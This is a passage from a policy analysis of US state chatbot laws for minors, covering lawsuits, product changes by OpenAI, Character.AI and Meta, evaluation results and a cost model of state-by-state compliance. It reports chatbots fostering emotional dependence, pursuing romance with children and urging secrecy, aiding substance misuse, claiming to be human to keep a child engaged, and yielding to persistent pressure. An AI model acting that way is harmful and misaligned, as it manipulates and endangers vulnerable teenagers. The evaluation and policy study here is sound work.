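| Type of failure | Without the teen prompt | With the teen prompt |
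|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding poorly to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The difference between the columns is a rough estimate of how many failures came from a missing rule. A few sentences of instruction prevented most of the failures involving romance and dependence. They made almost no difference to how models handled self-harm or hints of suicide, where a model has to recognise that a teenager is in danger before it can follow an instruction to help.

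The overall failure rates are higher than they would be for a typical conversation, because a model failed a criterion if it failed in any of a scenario's roughly nine versions. In single versions where the teenager accepted help, the failure rate was 19.9% without the prompt and 12.7% with it. With the prompt, overall failure rates across models ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

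Some models record their reasoning before they reply, which helps explain why they break rules. When the reasoning identified a risk but did not include every step the criterion required, 58% of replies failed, not much better than the 66% when it identified no risk. When it identified the risk and included every step, 14% failed. In a small share of cases, the reasoning identified the risk but included a deliberate decision to skip or postpone a step, usually because the teenager had already refused help. Teenagers who say they don't want to tell anyone are often the ones who most need to, though accepting their refusal may seem considerate.

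No teenagers checked whether the study's simulated teenagers were realistic, although clinicians rated samples and mostly found them so. The automated judge usually agreed with clinicians about which criteria applied, but agreed only moderately about how good the replies were, in a comparison of just 58 judgments. The differences between the two columns are probably more reliable than the exact rates, because the same judge scored both.

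### Why long conversations are harder

The more replies a model gives, the more likely it is to break a rule at least once. If each reply has an independent chance *p* of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that breaks a rule in one reply out of 100 therefore has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 replies and a 63% chance in 100 replies, a number a teenager can easily reach in an evening.

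Real replies aren't independent, because a model bases each one on the text before it, and that text can make a violation more likely. At the start, the operator's instructions make up much of the text. Two hours later they are a small part of it. The rest includes the girl's arguments, the things she has confided and any earlier replies in which the model went along with her, which can serve as examples for later replies.

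Mock and colleagues isolated one part of this effect by copying a conversation at the point where the model refused a request, then giving each copy a different next message. The teenager accepted the limit in one copy and used emotional pressure to keep asking in another. Everything before that message was identical, so the difference in failure rates came from her persistence. Without the teen prompt, pressure raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse and by 11.8 points for diagnosing mental health conditions. With the prompt, the increase fell to 4.0 points for substance misuse but only to 9.9 points for diagnosis.

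The effect was similar when the teenager turned down a suggestion to talk to somebody else. Failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt, but by only 1.6 with it. The prompt seems to stop most models from agreeing when a lonely teenager says that nobody else understands him.

A test that sends one prompt and scores one reply would miss all of this. OpenAI's August results show how misleading it can be to score a single reply. In its general self-harm test, which scores only the last reply in a fixed conversation, the new model scored 93.4% and the old one 93.7%. But the new model did significantly worse in simulated conversations, where the user reacts to each reply and every reply counts (see the table of OpenAI's scores). The company found no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. It still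 released the model, twelve days before it launched ChatGPT for Teens.

Single-prompt tests also can't show whether a chatbot notices danger that emerges gradually through hints. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in November that chatbots missed signs of a crisis spread across a conversation, which it called "missed breadcrumbs". It attributed this partly to chatbots processing each message independently, but language models normally read the earlier messages too. Mock and colleagues' examination of models' reasoning suggests a different weakness. At the opening of a conversation, the models left out a warning sign only 1% of the time, but 30% of the time they mentioned it without treating it as a risk.

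Researchers are moving towards longer tests. Mock and colleagues compared their evaluation with six earlier ones, only two of which scored whole conversations. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) used a model to play children aged 7 to 11 for five turns. Human reviewers found 70% of a sample of the model's questions clearly childlike and 4% not childlike at all. Even 20 exchanges are few compared with months of daily companionship, and a simulated child can't become attached to a chatbot as a real child might over that time.

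### Large assistants and small apps

Common Sense Media's earlier ratings, listed in its *Youth AI Safety Institute*, give little evidence that big companies comply. The group rated Meta AI an unacceptable risk, and ChatGPT 5 and both of Gemini's versions for minors high risk. It found that some mental health apps designed for teenagers did much better than ChatGPT on alerts. When a tester disclosed similar crises to those apps, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes.

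The makers of such an app can phone a parent more easily because they expect crises and have far fewer users. ChatGPT would have to pick out the same disclosures from a vast number of conversations about homework. But OpenAI has much more money to spend on the problem, and it chose to advertise the alerts.

There is much less evidence on small companion apps. Most evaluations test the underlying model, but *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) points out that product design also affects how an app behaves. Two companies could use the same model, with one instructing it to protect teenagers and the other instructing it to act like a jealous girlfriend. A good score for the model wouldn't show which company complied with the law.

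The SAFE-Teen results without the prompt suggest roughly how an app might behave when a small company rents a model and adds no instructions about teens. The developer could prevent much of the emotional dependence by adding just a few sentences of instructions. But a real companion app could do worse than the tested models, because its characters often have instructions to be affectionate and the tested models had none.

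Outside groups are also less likely to test a small app. Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT took more than two months and required psychiatrists, paid accounts and thousands of prompts. Testers can't repeat that for every character app, so they start with the products most children use, and companies with few users may go unexamined until a parent or prosecutor complains.

### What outsiders can check

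Testers can count refusals almost as easily as they can check for a break reminder, and many benchmarks treat a refusal as a safe answer. But *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child safety experts judge chatbots, argues that such benchmarks can't capture the full range of harms to young people. A chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm and says nothing else may pass the benchmark but leave the child without help.

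Flattery and emotional dependence are harder still to test, because a tester must first decide what counts. With the teen prompt, 15% of SAFE-Teen's results on emotional dependence were failures, but another 67% only partly met the standard. From the same transcripts, a company could report an 85% success rate by counting the partial results as successes, and a critic could report 18% by leaving them out. In 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of whether replies broke the company's policies on unhealthy dependence. The test measures how well the model follows OpenAI's rules, which may not match what New York or Washington forbids.

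New York bans flattery and California limits praise, but neither law includes a way to measure it. To enforce either rule consistently, an attorney general would need a set of test conversations, a scoring guide, and evidence that different judges give similar scores. SAFE-Teen's criteria could be a starting point, but its judge's agreement with clinicians was only moderate, which would give a defence lawyer ample grounds to challenge the results.

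Only OpenAI can fully answer some questions about how ChatGPT for Teens works. When it launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts took and how often the system failed to send one. Outsiders can test the last two on their own accounts, as Common Sense Media later did, but they can't see what happens on other people's accounts.

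Official reports will fill few of these gaps soon.

| Starting date | Report or audit | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2027 | Yearly certification of age-check methods under New York's rules | Publication not required |
| 1 July 2027 | Operators' yearly reports to California on crisis referrals and protocols | Data that the state publishes |
| By 1 January 2029 | First independent audits of larger operators in California | A high-level summary |
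| From 2032 | Audits of smaller operators in California | A high-level summary |

Meta's settlement with the states would add a yearly audit, though perhaps not of its chatbots.

California's referral reports will come first, but they will show only how many referrals an operator made, not the more important number it missed. Common Sense Media could calculate how many ChatGPT missed because psychiatrists had already decided which prompts needed a referral. An operator would have to give clinicians a sample of real conversations to review, including ones its software never flagged, and SB 243 doesn't require that.

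## Did the laws cause the changes, or did something else?

Lawsuits explain most of the large changes to children's chatbots better than the new state laws do. Companies usually made those changes before any law required them, and some companies went further than any chatbot law then in force required. The clearest effects of SB 243, California's 2025 law, are smaller, such as the crisis protocols that small apps now publish.

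The laws may still have affected chatbots before taking effect. A company can change its product because it expects a bill to pass, or because it hopes a voluntary change will make the bill unnecessary. Families who sue are also using the law, but they rely on older rules about negligence and defective products. By 2026, companies were also influencing legislation, as OpenAI helped shape the California bill that would regulate it.

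### The order of events

The table covers the main events in California and New York, and the national ones. Most other states' laws do not apply until 2027.

| Date | Bills and laws | Lawsuits and official pressure | Product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI moves to block sexual chats with minors |
| December 2024 | | Character.AI faces a second suit | Character.AI adds reminders that its characters are not real |
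| May 2025 | New York passes its first companion law | Judge lets Garcia's case proceed | |
| August 2025 | | The Raines sue OpenAI (26th) | ChatGPT shows break reminders (4th) |
| September 2025 | | Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry; California's attorney general warns OpenAI | OpenAI announces parental controls (2nd), then launches them |
| October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes AB 1064 (13th) | | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors (29th) |
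| November 2025 | New York's first law takes effect (5th) | | Character.AI starts to end the chats (24th) |
| December 2025 | | 42 attorneys general write to AI companies (9th) | OpenAI publishes its Under-18 Principles (18th) |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect (1st); OpenAI and Common Sense Media merge their ballot measures (9th) | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families | OpenAI introduces age prediction; Meta announces the suspension of its characters for teenagers (23rd) |
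| June–July 2026 | California legislators amend SB 1119 (25 June) | Florida sues OpenAI (June) | OpenAI widens its parental alerts; Meta introduces its own (July) |
| August 2026 | Legislators amend SB 1119 again (28th) and pass it (31st) | New Mexico court orders Meta to change its teen safeguards | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens (18th) |
| September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 1119 (10th) | | |
| October 2026 | Hochul signs New York's second law (28th) | Eight more states sue OpenAI (14th) | Meta adds parental supervision to its AI app |

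The timing of a change can be misleading evidence of its cause. Less than 24 hours after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The veto removed no obstacle to that product, because AB 1064 was about children. *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from the office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, nevertheless presented the announcement as proof that AI companies put profits before children.

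A feature's wording is better evidence. If the wording reproduces an odd detail of a statute, such as a three-hour interval, the statute probably caused the feature, unless legislators copied the detail from the feature. The company's explanation also helps, although a company being sued has reason not to say that its old product was dangerous.

| Change | Timing | Match with a law then in force or about to apply | Reason the company gave |
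|---|---|---|---|
| Pi and JanitorAI publish crisis protocols | After SB 243 | Direct | Compliance with California law |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243 | None: SB 243 permits such chats | News reports and questions from regulators |
| ChatGPT break reminders | Ten weeks before Newsom signed SB 243 | Half of the required message | Healthy use |
| ChatGPT parental controls | Within weeks of the Raine suit, before the signing | None | Letting families manage settings |
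| OpenAI's Under-18 Principles | Two weeks before SB 243 applied | Stricter than SB 243 on romance and dependence | Setting standards for how models treat young people |
| ChatGPT age prediction | In SB 243's first month | None: SB 243 gave operators a reason not to estimate ages | Applying teen protections automatically |
| Meta suspends its characters for teenagers | Three weeks after SB 243 applied | None | Preparing a new version with parental controls |
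| ChatGPT for Teens | 13 days before the legislature passed SB 1119 | Close to several coming rules, but not those on memory or time | Giving teenagers a safer version with help for learning |

Only the crisis protocols meet all three tests. California requires operators to publish them, and a small character app would have little other reason to do so.

SB 243 was perhaps too weak to do much more. Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against California's chatbot measures, according to an advocacy group cited in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Common Sense Media's Jim Steyer said the industry had weakened the law until it was "basically a Nothing Burger". His description was unfair to the rules on crises, but the law allows a chatbot to romantically pursue a 15-year-old, so it can't explain why a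 company stopped its chatbots from doing so.

### Why Character.AI shut teenagers out

Character.AI's first restrictions can't have been a response to a companion chatbot law, because no state had passed one yet. On the day Garcia sued, the company introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Such changes take more than a day to design, so the company had presumably prepared them earlier, perhaps because it knew a suit was coming.

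Character.AI's legal risk grew in 2025. In May the judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred Garcia's case, and let the case go ahead on a product liability theory, according to the July 2026 analysis of SB 1119 by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. More families sued in September, including the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had died by suicide after months of conversations on the app. Every open-ended chat with a teenager now carried a risk of liability, and the company could not remove that risk by fixing a few characters because users kept inventing new ones.

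SB 243 would have let Character.AI keep serving minors if it added reminders, a crisis protocol and limits on sexual content, but the company gave up a large part of its service to them. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that about two million of its 20 million users would leave. The company is unlikely to have accepted that loss just to comply with SB 243.

In its announcement, Character.AI cited news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That concern is about open-ended chat itself, whereas SB 243 mostly regulates how operators provide it. The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, gave Mashable a slightly different account in an interview that CCStartup reposted. He denied that the company was responding to specific safety concerns and called the decision "the right thing to do" while the long-term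 effects on teenagers remained unknown.

The regulators probably included the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. It was examining seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Character.AI bans teen chats amid lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny*. Stricter laws were also possible. In his veto message on AB 1064, Newsom had promised to work on another children's bill the following year, and two U.S. senators made an announcement on the subject the day before Character.AI acted.

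Litigation is still the best single explanation. It began first, put a lot of money at risk, and concerned the feature that the company removed. Fear of new rules may explain when the company removed it. Internal emails could show how executives weighed the two, and a trial might have made those emails public, but Garcia's case settled in January 2026, so they probably won't become public through that case.

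### What moved OpenAI

OpenAI introduced break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued, so the lawsuit did not cause the change. Legislators were already debating SB 243, which could have prompted it. But a company working from the bill would surely have included a statement that ChatGPT isn't human, and OpenAI's sample reminder did not have one.

The parental controls are much easier to explain, since they seem to be a response to the Raine lawsuit. OpenAI announced them on 2 September 2025, a week after the suit, and SB 243 does not require parental controls. The Assembly committee's analysis also ties OpenAI's controls to the Raine case, and says that companies acted "in response to lawsuits and growing concerns over harms to children". The analysis is persuasive because the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, writes chatbot bills and had reason to credit legislation.

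The committee's list also includes changes that don't seem to be responses to lawsuits. Snap blocked drug-related keywords and let parents restrict its My AI chatbot. xAI launched a Kids Mode for Grok in August 2025, with filters for mature topics and PIN-protected settings. Concern for reputation may be enough to explain these measures, since they cost little and don't change the main product.

OpenAI published its Under-18 Principles nine days after the attorneys general wrote to it. The American Psychological Association had already reviewed an early draft, so the work almost certainly began before the letter. SB 243 was about to take effect and may have affected the publication date, but it can't explain the principles' content, since it has no rule on romance or emotional dependence.

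Age prediction served a commercial purpose as well as a protective one. OpenAI had announced its plan for adult content, including erotica, three months earlier and needed to identify teenagers to keep them out of it. The Raine suit also gave the company a reason to treat teenagers more carefully. OpenAI would have had both reasons without SB 243.

In July 2026, OpenAI extended its parental alerts to cover teenagers whose accounts it closes over violence. No U.S. chatbot law then in force required a company to warn parents about violence. The change more closely fits the facts of a shooting that February, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to the committee's analysis, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months before the shooting, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not told the police. This doesn't prove that the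 shooting prompted the change, but the shooting is a more plausible explanation than anything in SB 243.

### Letters, inquiries and state suits

Officials could press companies without a new chatbot law. In September 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told OpenAI that he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's effects on children and teenagers, and the FTC opened its inquiry the same month, as Newsday reported. Neither step required a change, but a company that must explain to investigators how it protects children has a good reason to strengthen those protections first. OpenAI launched its parental controls that month. The Raine suit came earlier and probably had more influence, though the official pressure may have sped up the launch.

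The letter of 9 December 2025 was broader. Forty-two attorneys general sent it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Character.AI's maker and several other companies. They described parents' reports of chatbots that pursued romances with children and told them to hide it, and of one that claimed to be human and to feel abandoned so that a child would stay longer. Their sixteen demands included testing models for sycophancy before release, submitting to independent audits, and recalling a chatbot if the company couldn't stop dangerous replies. They also wanted named executives to be accountable for safety, with their performance reviews tied to the results.

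The letter had a more visible effect on legislation than on products. The Assembly committee reprinted all sixteen demands in its analysis and marked the ones that SB 1119 would directly affect. The final act includes audits, risk assessments and a way to report incidents, but it does not require recalls or regulate how companies evaluate their managers.

The state suits against OpenAI came too late to explain most of the company's changes. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation in April 2026, after reports that the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University had exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT. The state sued in June. By then OpenAI had already introduced parental controls, the Under-18 Principles and age prediction. Florida's suit could have influenced ChatGPT for Teens, which followed in August, but a product with its own study tools must have taken longer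 than two months to plan.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, after all the OpenAI changes in the table. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. ABC News reports that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws, so this pressure too comes from general law. If the states win, a court could order changes that no chatbot statute requires. OpenAI might also agree to such changes in a settlement, as Meta has done for its social media apps.

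Meta deleted its permissive rules on romance in August 2025 after Reuters asked about them, so journalism is the obvious cause of that change. Meta announced the suspension of its AI characters in January 2026, seven months before a New Mexico court ordered it to overhaul teen safeguards on Facebook and Instagram. The order therefore didn't cause the suspension, though the litigation behind the order may have contributed. TechRepublic reports that the order includes protections involving AI chatbots but doesn't describe them. If Meta brings the characters back, those protections may limit what the characters can say to teenagers.

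### How OpenAI came to support a state law

In 2025 OpenAI was trying to limit state regulation. Its lobbyists opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. When Newsom vetoed the bill, TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, thanked him for his "thoughtful consideration", according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had also said he supported a single national approach instead of separate state rules.

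California voters can pass laws directly, so after the veto Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on children and AI. OpenAI proposed a competing measure, and the two organisations merged them on 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the combined text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and that OpenAI fully supported it.

Each side had something to gain. Steyer told KQED that polls showed overwhelming support for stronger protections, so OpenAI risked spending a campaign season opposing a popular children's measure and losing. Lehane said that a partner trusted by parents would help the company earn the "societal license to be able to operate". Common Sense Media gained the support of an opponent that had helped defeat its last bill.

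Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, objected to putting the rules in the state constitution, where later legislatures would find them hard to revise. In March a coalition published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes" and was difficult to enforce. The sponsors put the measure on hold, and Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks used its framework for their bills.

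OpenAI then negotiated over the bill instead of fighting it. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Ann O'Leary worked with the bill's three authors and that the talks sometimes grew heated. OpenAI told legislators that ChatGPT has no endless feed and that most teenagers use it for specific projects. A company spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". That may be true, but a company that didn't want the law to look like its own work would also say so.

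Forlini says that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the bill because it does not admit users under 18. The exemption in the final text is slightly narrower, because an operator that excludes children must still determine users' ages.

The most disputed lobbying came in the last week of August. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that Altman tried to speak to the governor about the bill. On Friday, August 28, legislators amended the bill, narrowing families' right to sue. OpenAI's letter supporting the bill is dated the same day. A person familiar with the matter denied that Altman and Newsom spoke directly that week, and no public evidence shows who asked for the change. Still, OpenAI clearly benefited from it and publicly endorsed the bill only when the final wording was settled.

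Not every late concession can be attributed to OpenAI. For example, the June draft required yearly audits, while the final act requires one every two years. Companies must have welcomed that change, but Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that wanted a stronger bill, had recommended it. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill was too burdensome. When several groups want an amendment, we can't tell from its text which of them obtained it.

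### Did California copy ChatGPT for Teens?

OpenAI presented its new product as a model for the law. Ten days after ChatGPT for Teens launched, O'Leary wrote in OpenAI's letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), that the product had put the company's commitment to automatic protection "into practice". The next table compares the product with the ballot measure, as the sponsors summarised it, and with the final act. Most of the act's duties start on 1 July 2027.

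| Subject | Ballot measure, January 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | SB 1119 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance with minors | No simulated romantic relationships | No romantic engagement | Reasonable measures against romantic interest |
| Emotional dependence | No manipulation through dependence | No encouragement of dependence | Reasonable measures against encouraging emotional reliance |
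| Claiming to be human | No making children think so | No claims to be human or sentient | Reasonable measures against claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Signs of self-harm | Parental alerts | Alerts to linked parents; crisis referrals | Crisis referrals; for imminent threats, a parental alert or a quick link to a crisis line |
| Time limits | Parents can set them | Break reminders; quiet hours if a parent sets them | One hour a session and two hours a day unless a parent changes them |
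| Memory | Not in the summary | Apparently on unless a parent turns it off | Off unless a parent turns it on, with exceptions |
| Independent audits | Yearly | Not part of the product | Every two years, the first by 2029 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | None | Public prosecutors, and families for actual harm |

The three columns are so similar on romance, dependence and claims to be human that someone clearly borrowed from someone else. OpenAI already had a rule limiting romantic role-play in December 2025, before the merged ballot measure existed and eight months before the final act. So for ChatGPT, SB 1119 largely writes existing rules about conversation into law.

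But OpenAI may not have been the legislators' source. AB 1064 had targeted sexual and manipulative replies before OpenAI published any Under-18 Principles, and New York's bill built on AB 1064. In July 2026 the Children's Advocacy Institute and a parents' group asked the Assembly committee to take up parts of the New York bill. A teachers' union wanted an explicit ban on simulated affection and friendship with children. The committee's staff then suggested bringing the two bills closer together, and legislators added the rule against romantic interest the following month. These groups could have brought the rule into the statute even without ChatGPT for Teens.

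Even when a law copies what a company already does, it makes the practice mandatory. OpenAI can rewrite its Model Spec at any time, as it did when it relaxed its limits on adult content, but after July 2027 it can't drop the rule against romance with minors without breaking California law. The same duties will also bind competitors that hadn't published similar rules, which may be part of the duties' appeal to OpenAI. It has already paid for age prediction and teen rules, so it loses little when the law makes its rivals pay for them too.

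SB 1119 is weaker in one respect than the ballot measure OpenAI backed in January. The measure's sponsors promised alerts to parents when a child showed signs of self-harm, but SB 1119 lets an operator offer a quick connection to a crisis line instead. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators would have to alert parents, but that describes the ballot measure better than the law.

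SB 1119 requires much stricter default settings than companies use now. OpenAI lets a teenager use ChatGPT freely until a parent links an account and restricts it, whereas the act applies restrictions from the start and lets a linked parent relax them. If a teenager unlinks her account today, the main effect is that her parent stops getting alerts. Under the act, she would presumably also go back to the default limit of two hours a day.

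ChatGPT for Teens also does not provide for risk assessments before release, outside audits or suits by families. OpenAI tests its models and publishes some results, but it decides what to test and when to report. A family with a claim under SB 1119 can ask a court to order a change.

OpenAI's letter lists seven provisions that the company supports, including age checks, audits, parental tools and limits on advertising. The list does not include the fixed time limits, the default against memory, the rule on flattery or families' right to sue. In the same letter, O'Leary looked forward to "opportunities to improve key provisions" as the law was carried out, which reads like an early request for amendments.

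Memory will be the clearest test of whether a state law alone can change a chatbot. If a 14-year-old's account starts with memory off in July 2027, SB 1119 will be the obvious reason, because OpenAI defended the feature to Newsom and has a commercial interest in keeping it on.

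## Do state rules become national behaviour?

If OpenAI turns memory off for 14-year-olds in California in July 2027, it will have to decide what to do for 14-year-olds in Texas, where no law requires the change. It could run two versions of ChatGPT for Teens or follow California's rule across the country. If most companies followed California's rule nationwide, it would become a de facto national standard.

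### The California effect

David Vogel, in *Trading up* (1995), called this kind of spread the California effect. California has a large market and often sets strict consumer and environmental rules. A manufacturer that wants to sell there must meet them, and may find it cheaper to make one product for the whole country than to run two production lines. California's rules can therefore change products nationwide without any other state passing a law. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, calls the results "de facto national regulatory standards".

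Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, applied the idea to the European Union and called the result the Brussels effect. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) argues that the effect requires a large market and a regulator that wants strict rules and has the institutions to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers, rather than to investors, who can take their money elsewhere. Companies must also find it better to follow one rule everywhere than a different rule in each place, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

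The first four conditions make a company comply only inside the regulator's territory, while the fifth determines whether it behaves the same way elsewhere. In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that the fifth "does the most analytical work" in the theory.

A company may have economic, legal or technical reasons not to divide its business by market. Dow Chemical made all its production meet EU chemical rules because separate products would have cost too much. U.S. authorities approved General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, but the EU blocked it in 2001, and the two American companies couldn't merge in the United States alone. Google changed its data practices worldwide because it had trouble separating European data from the rest. Film distributors, by contrast, gave DVDs region codes so they could sell discs with different content and prices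 in different parts of the world.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to AI, asking whether the EU's planned rules would spread abroad. In the United States, chatbots for children have turned out to be more like DVDs, which companies can sell in different versions for different regions, than like chemicals, which they tend to make to a single standard.

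### Market, enforcement, strictness and mobility

California has about 39 million residents and New York about 20 million. Together they have roughly 17% of the U.S. population, and the twelve states with companion chatbot laws have about 30% of it. Large AI companies are unlikely to abandon markets of that size.

But the strictest rules protect only minors, and a company can stop serving minors without leaving a state. Anthropic doesn't allow them as users, and Character.AI no longer offers them open-ended chat. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the company doesn't show ads to accounts it places in its teen version, so teenagers may also bring in less money than adults. California therefore has less leverage over a chatbot company than its population suggests.

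Bradford stresses the power to punish companies that don't comply. The states have that power, but its strength varies a lot. *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that Colorado can seek $5,000 per violation and counts every forbidden reply separately. A hundred such replies could cost an operator $500,000, the most it could owe in total under Idaho's or Iowa's law. States can also enforce rules on notices more easily than rules on flattery, because they have no agreed way to measure flattery.

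California and New York both want strict rules, but on different things. Bradford anticipated that in such cases a company that can't separate its markets might have to combine the strictest rules from each place, and so follow a standard that no single regulator asked for.

California's and New York's laws also depend on where the user is, which a company can't easily change. OpenAI could move its headquarters to Texas and still owe the same duties, because California's SB 243 covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains. New York's new law depends on the user's physical location, so it still covers a boy in Buffalo who uses a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in Ohio. The chatbot's operator may not know he is in New York, which affects the cost of running two versions.

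### How easily can an operator divide a chatbot?

Operators already give adults and teenagers different versions of their chatbots, and varying those versions by state would mostly mean changing settings. An operator could turn memory off, limit daily use or show an hourly notice only for accounts in certain states. For a teenager in New York, it could also add a paragraph to the model's standing instructions telling it not to offer opinions.

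Training is much harder to vary by state, because the same trained model usually answers users everywhere. If OpenAI used training to comply with New York's ban on flattery, a boy in Ohio would probably get less flattery too. OpenAI could avoid this by using standing instructions that apply only to New York users. How far a state's rule spreads may therefore depend on an engineering decision that the legislature did not consider.

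JanitorAI, a small character app, shows how easily a chatbot company can apply different rules in different places. Since spring 2026 it has required age checks from users whose internet addresses are in Australia, Brazil or the United Kingdom. JanitorAI's *Age Verification for Australia, Brazil, and the UK* says that the company added the checks only because the law required it to act, and that it chose them over blocking those countries. Users elsewhere saw no change, and in June the company had no plans to extend the checks.

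California will require operators to determine users' ages from January, so JanitorAI must decide by then how to respond. It already detects users' locations from their internet addresses, so it could add California to the list of places where it checks ages without also checking users in Nevada.

The statutes don't prevent companies from offering different versions of a chatbot in different states, whereas the Honeywell merger had to go ahead everywhere or nowhere. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, conduct takes place wholly outside New York if the user is physically outside the state. A teenager chatting on a train from Manhattan to Newark therefore loses the law's protection on crossing into New Jersey.

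Reputation is a better reason to keep one version. Bradford said in her interview that some companies would damage their reputation by telling one group of customers that they care less about its interests than another's. OpenAI would struggle to explain to a mother in Ohio why its chatbot is allowed to court her son but not a child in California. It would have less trouble explaining a difference in memory settings, since many parents would see memory as a convenience.

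Separate versions could also hurt an operator in court. If the boy in Ohio came to harm and his mother sued over a defective design, her lawyers could use the California version as evidence that a safer design was feasible, even if Ohio had no chatbot law. Lawsuits have probably changed chatbots more than statutes have, so this risk could matter more to an operator than the engineering work.

### When a separate version pays

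A simple calculation shows which rules a company is likely to apply nationally. Let *V* be the yearly value it would lose by applying a strict rule everywhere, and *s* the strict states' share of that loss. Let *M* be the yearly cost of building and running a second version, and *L* the penalties the company should expect because some users in strict states wrongly get the ordinary version.

With one national rule, the company loses *V*. With two versions, it loses only *sV*, but it also pays *M* + *L*. The separate version is cheaper when *sV* + *M* + *L* is less than *V*, or

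*V* × (1 − *s*) > *M* + *L*

If *V* is $10 million and *s* is 0.25, a separate version protects $7.5 million of value outside the strict states. It pays only if *M* and *L* total less than $7.5 million.

*L* is the hardest part to estimate. New York's maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, which would mean $25,000 per child if a court counted violations that way. If location software wrongly gave the ordinary version to 2,000 minors in the strict states, penalties at that rate could total $50 million. If the company thinks there is a 5% chance of paying that amount, *L* is $2.5 million. With *M* at $2 million, the separate version saves $3 million a year. If the chance rises to 15%, *L* becomes $7.5 million, and one national rule is cheaper by $2 million.

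The next table compares a cheap rule with an expensive one. All its numbers are illustrative.

| | Break reminder | Memory off | Memory off, after more states adopt the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value lost if applied everywhere (*V*) | $0.2 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Strict states' share (*s*) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Value a separate version protects | $0.15 million | $7.5 million | $4 million |
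| Cost of a separate version (*M* + *L*) | $0.5 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Cheaper choice | One national rule | Separate version | One national rule |

Cheap duties should therefore spread quickly, because no company would build a separate product just to leave out break reminders in Texas. Expensive ones should stay within the states that require them until enough other states adopt them. In the memory example, that happens when the strict states account for 55% of the value. California and New York have the tightest limits on memory, but only about 17% of the population. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that other states could adopt either state's approach when their legislatures return in 2027, according to ABC News. Each state that did so would raise *s*.

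The calculation leaves out some things that would favour a single version. Parents might prefer a stricter chatbot, which would make *V* smaller than the company fears, or even negative. The formula also assumes only one strict rule. If five states wrote five different rules about memory, a company that wanted to match each of them would have to pay roughly *M* five times.

### Where the changes applied

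Companies have varied their chatbots by country, but no major operator appears to have announced a version for a single U.S. state or withdrawn from a state because of a chatbot law.

| Change | Where it first applied | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends minors' open-ended chats (November 2025) | United States | Other countries later |
| Character.AI age checks (November 2025) | United States | Other countries, one at a time |
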